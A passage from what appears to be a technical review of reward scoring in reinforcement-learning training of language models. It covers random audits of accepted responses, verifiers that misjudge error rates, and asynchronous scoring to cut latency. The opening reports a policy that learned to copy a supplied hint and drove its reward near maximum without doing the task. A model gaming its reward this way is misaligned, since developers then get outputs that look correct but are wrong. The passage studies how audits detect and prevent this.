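| Corrected with $v$, all accepted responses audited | 98.9% | 97.2% |
| Corrected with $v$, a quarter audited | 99.5% | 95.2% |
| Direct correction, a quarter audited | 99.5% | 96.1% |

Without audits, the policy learned to copy the hint almost every time, while its reward rose to nearly the maximum. Auditing a quarter of the accepted responses prevented this, with an average of 72 audits per run. The direct correction did just as well in the end, but with full auditing the adjusted correction worked faster, reaching 85.0% accuracy by round 5 versus 65.6% for the direct one.

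The task made random audits unusually effective. Before reinforcement learning, Moya and colleagues fine-tuned the model on examples that copied the hint. After that, 39% of its responses were accepted errors, so even a few audits would find some. The audits were also always correct, whereas a developer auditing real code would need better tests or a careful reviewer.

Random audits are less useful against rare errors. To keep the estimate of $\hat h$ correct on average, each error found must be weighted by the inverse of its chance of being audited. If a batch contains eight accepted errors and the developer audits 1% of responses, the audits miss all eight 92% of the time. When an audit does find an error, that error gets a weight of 100, which makes the updates very noisy.

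Rajput, Chauhan and Kosaraju (2026), in *Cheap Verifiers, Large Blind Spots*, report a much weaker effect from random audits. They simulated a system in which a verifier accepts or rejects a cheap model's answers, and the cheap model trains on corrections to the rejected ones. Auditing 40% of all answers lowered the final error rate only from 25% to 22%, because the verifier could already judge most of the audited answers. Using four verifiers with different weaknesses lowered it to 14%. Audits probably helped more in the digit task because they covered only accepted responses, a large share of which were wrong.

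Audits can measure how often a scorer is wrong even when they correct little. Rajput and colleagues also trained a 7-billion-parameter model on grade-school mathematics, with GPT-4o-mini as the verifier. The error rate of the delivered answers stayed near 3% when measured by the verifier, but the true rate ranged from 14% to 32%, and a developer who relied on the verifier would not have noticed the difference. Auditing a random sample of 200 answers would usually estimate a true error rate of 10% to within about 4 percentage points.

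A developer could combine audits with uncertainty routing by checking every uncertain comparison and a random 5% of the confident ones, then counting each audited confident comparison 20 times. The random checks are needed because the unbiased estimate that Moya and colleagues use requires every accepted response to have a known, non-zero chance of an audit, and a router with a fixed threshold never checks confident comparisons. Neither group tested this combination.

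### Scoring while the policy is still writing

Asynchronous scoring shortens the wait for slow checks without skipping any of them. Responses in a batch finish at different times, so the system can send each finished response to a scorer while the policy is still writing the others. *AlphaGRPO* (2026), which trains an image-generating model, splits each batch into four parts, sends each part to the judge when that part is ready, and collects the rewards just before the policy update.

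Suppose the policy needs 300 seconds to write a batch, each check takes 30 seconds, and the scoring machines need 100 seconds to check the whole batch. If scoring starts only after generation ends, each round takes 400 seconds. Asynchronous scoring can shorten the round to a minimum of 330 seconds, because the check on the last response cannot start until the policy has written it. If the machines needed 500 seconds to check the batch, scoring would be the bottleneck, and the round would take more than 500 seconds.

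In *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training*, the choice of judge affected step time about as much as the scheduling did. Scoring with a 35-billion-parameter judge after generation made each training step 79.9% longer than with rule-based rewards. Running the same judge asynchronously cut the extra time to 43.5%, and switching to a faster judge cut it to 7.7%.

Slow programs cause a different delay. In the *RollPacker* (2025) experiments, programs could run for up to 30 seconds before the system stopped them. Those that reached the limit received no reward, yet they raised scoring to nearly 22% of training time. A shorter limit reduces this delay, and many correct programs finish much faster than 30 seconds, but a limit that is too short would reject slow but correct programs.

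Skipping slow checks may save little time when training coding agents. *Dockerless* (2026) compares three ways of scoring an agent's attempts at repairing software, one of which runs the tests. The attempts took 2,308 seconds on average, and scoring added between 41 and 180 seconds. The slowest scorer accounted for 7.2% of the total time, so a developer may as well run the tests on every attempt.

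Uncertainty routing limits how much asynchronous scoring can help, because the reward model cannot compare two responses until both are complete. In a group of four, the slowest response belongs to three of the six pairs, so half of the comparisons have to wait for it. A judge that grades responses individually would have only the slowest response left to grade.

Asynchronous scoring hides delay but does not reduce computation. By default, the training library verl runs its reward model on the same GPUs as the policy and starts scoring only after all the responses are complete. According to Ding's *Reward Loop*, the reward model needs its own GPUs to score each response as it arrives. *RollPacker* notes that systems often reserve a fixed share of their GPUs, for example 25%, for the judge, and the policy cannot use those GPUs even when the judge is idle. Routing reduces the number of judge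 calls, so it can save money even when asynchronous scoring has already hidden the delay, though the saving is small if the judge is cheap.

The policy update must also wait for the last reward in each group, because every advantage depends on the whole group. Some systems avoid this wait by training the policy on other responses in the meantime. The late rewards then apply to responses from an older version of the policy. ROLL Flash, the training system described in *Part II* (2025), therefore limits how many versions behind the current policy a response may be.
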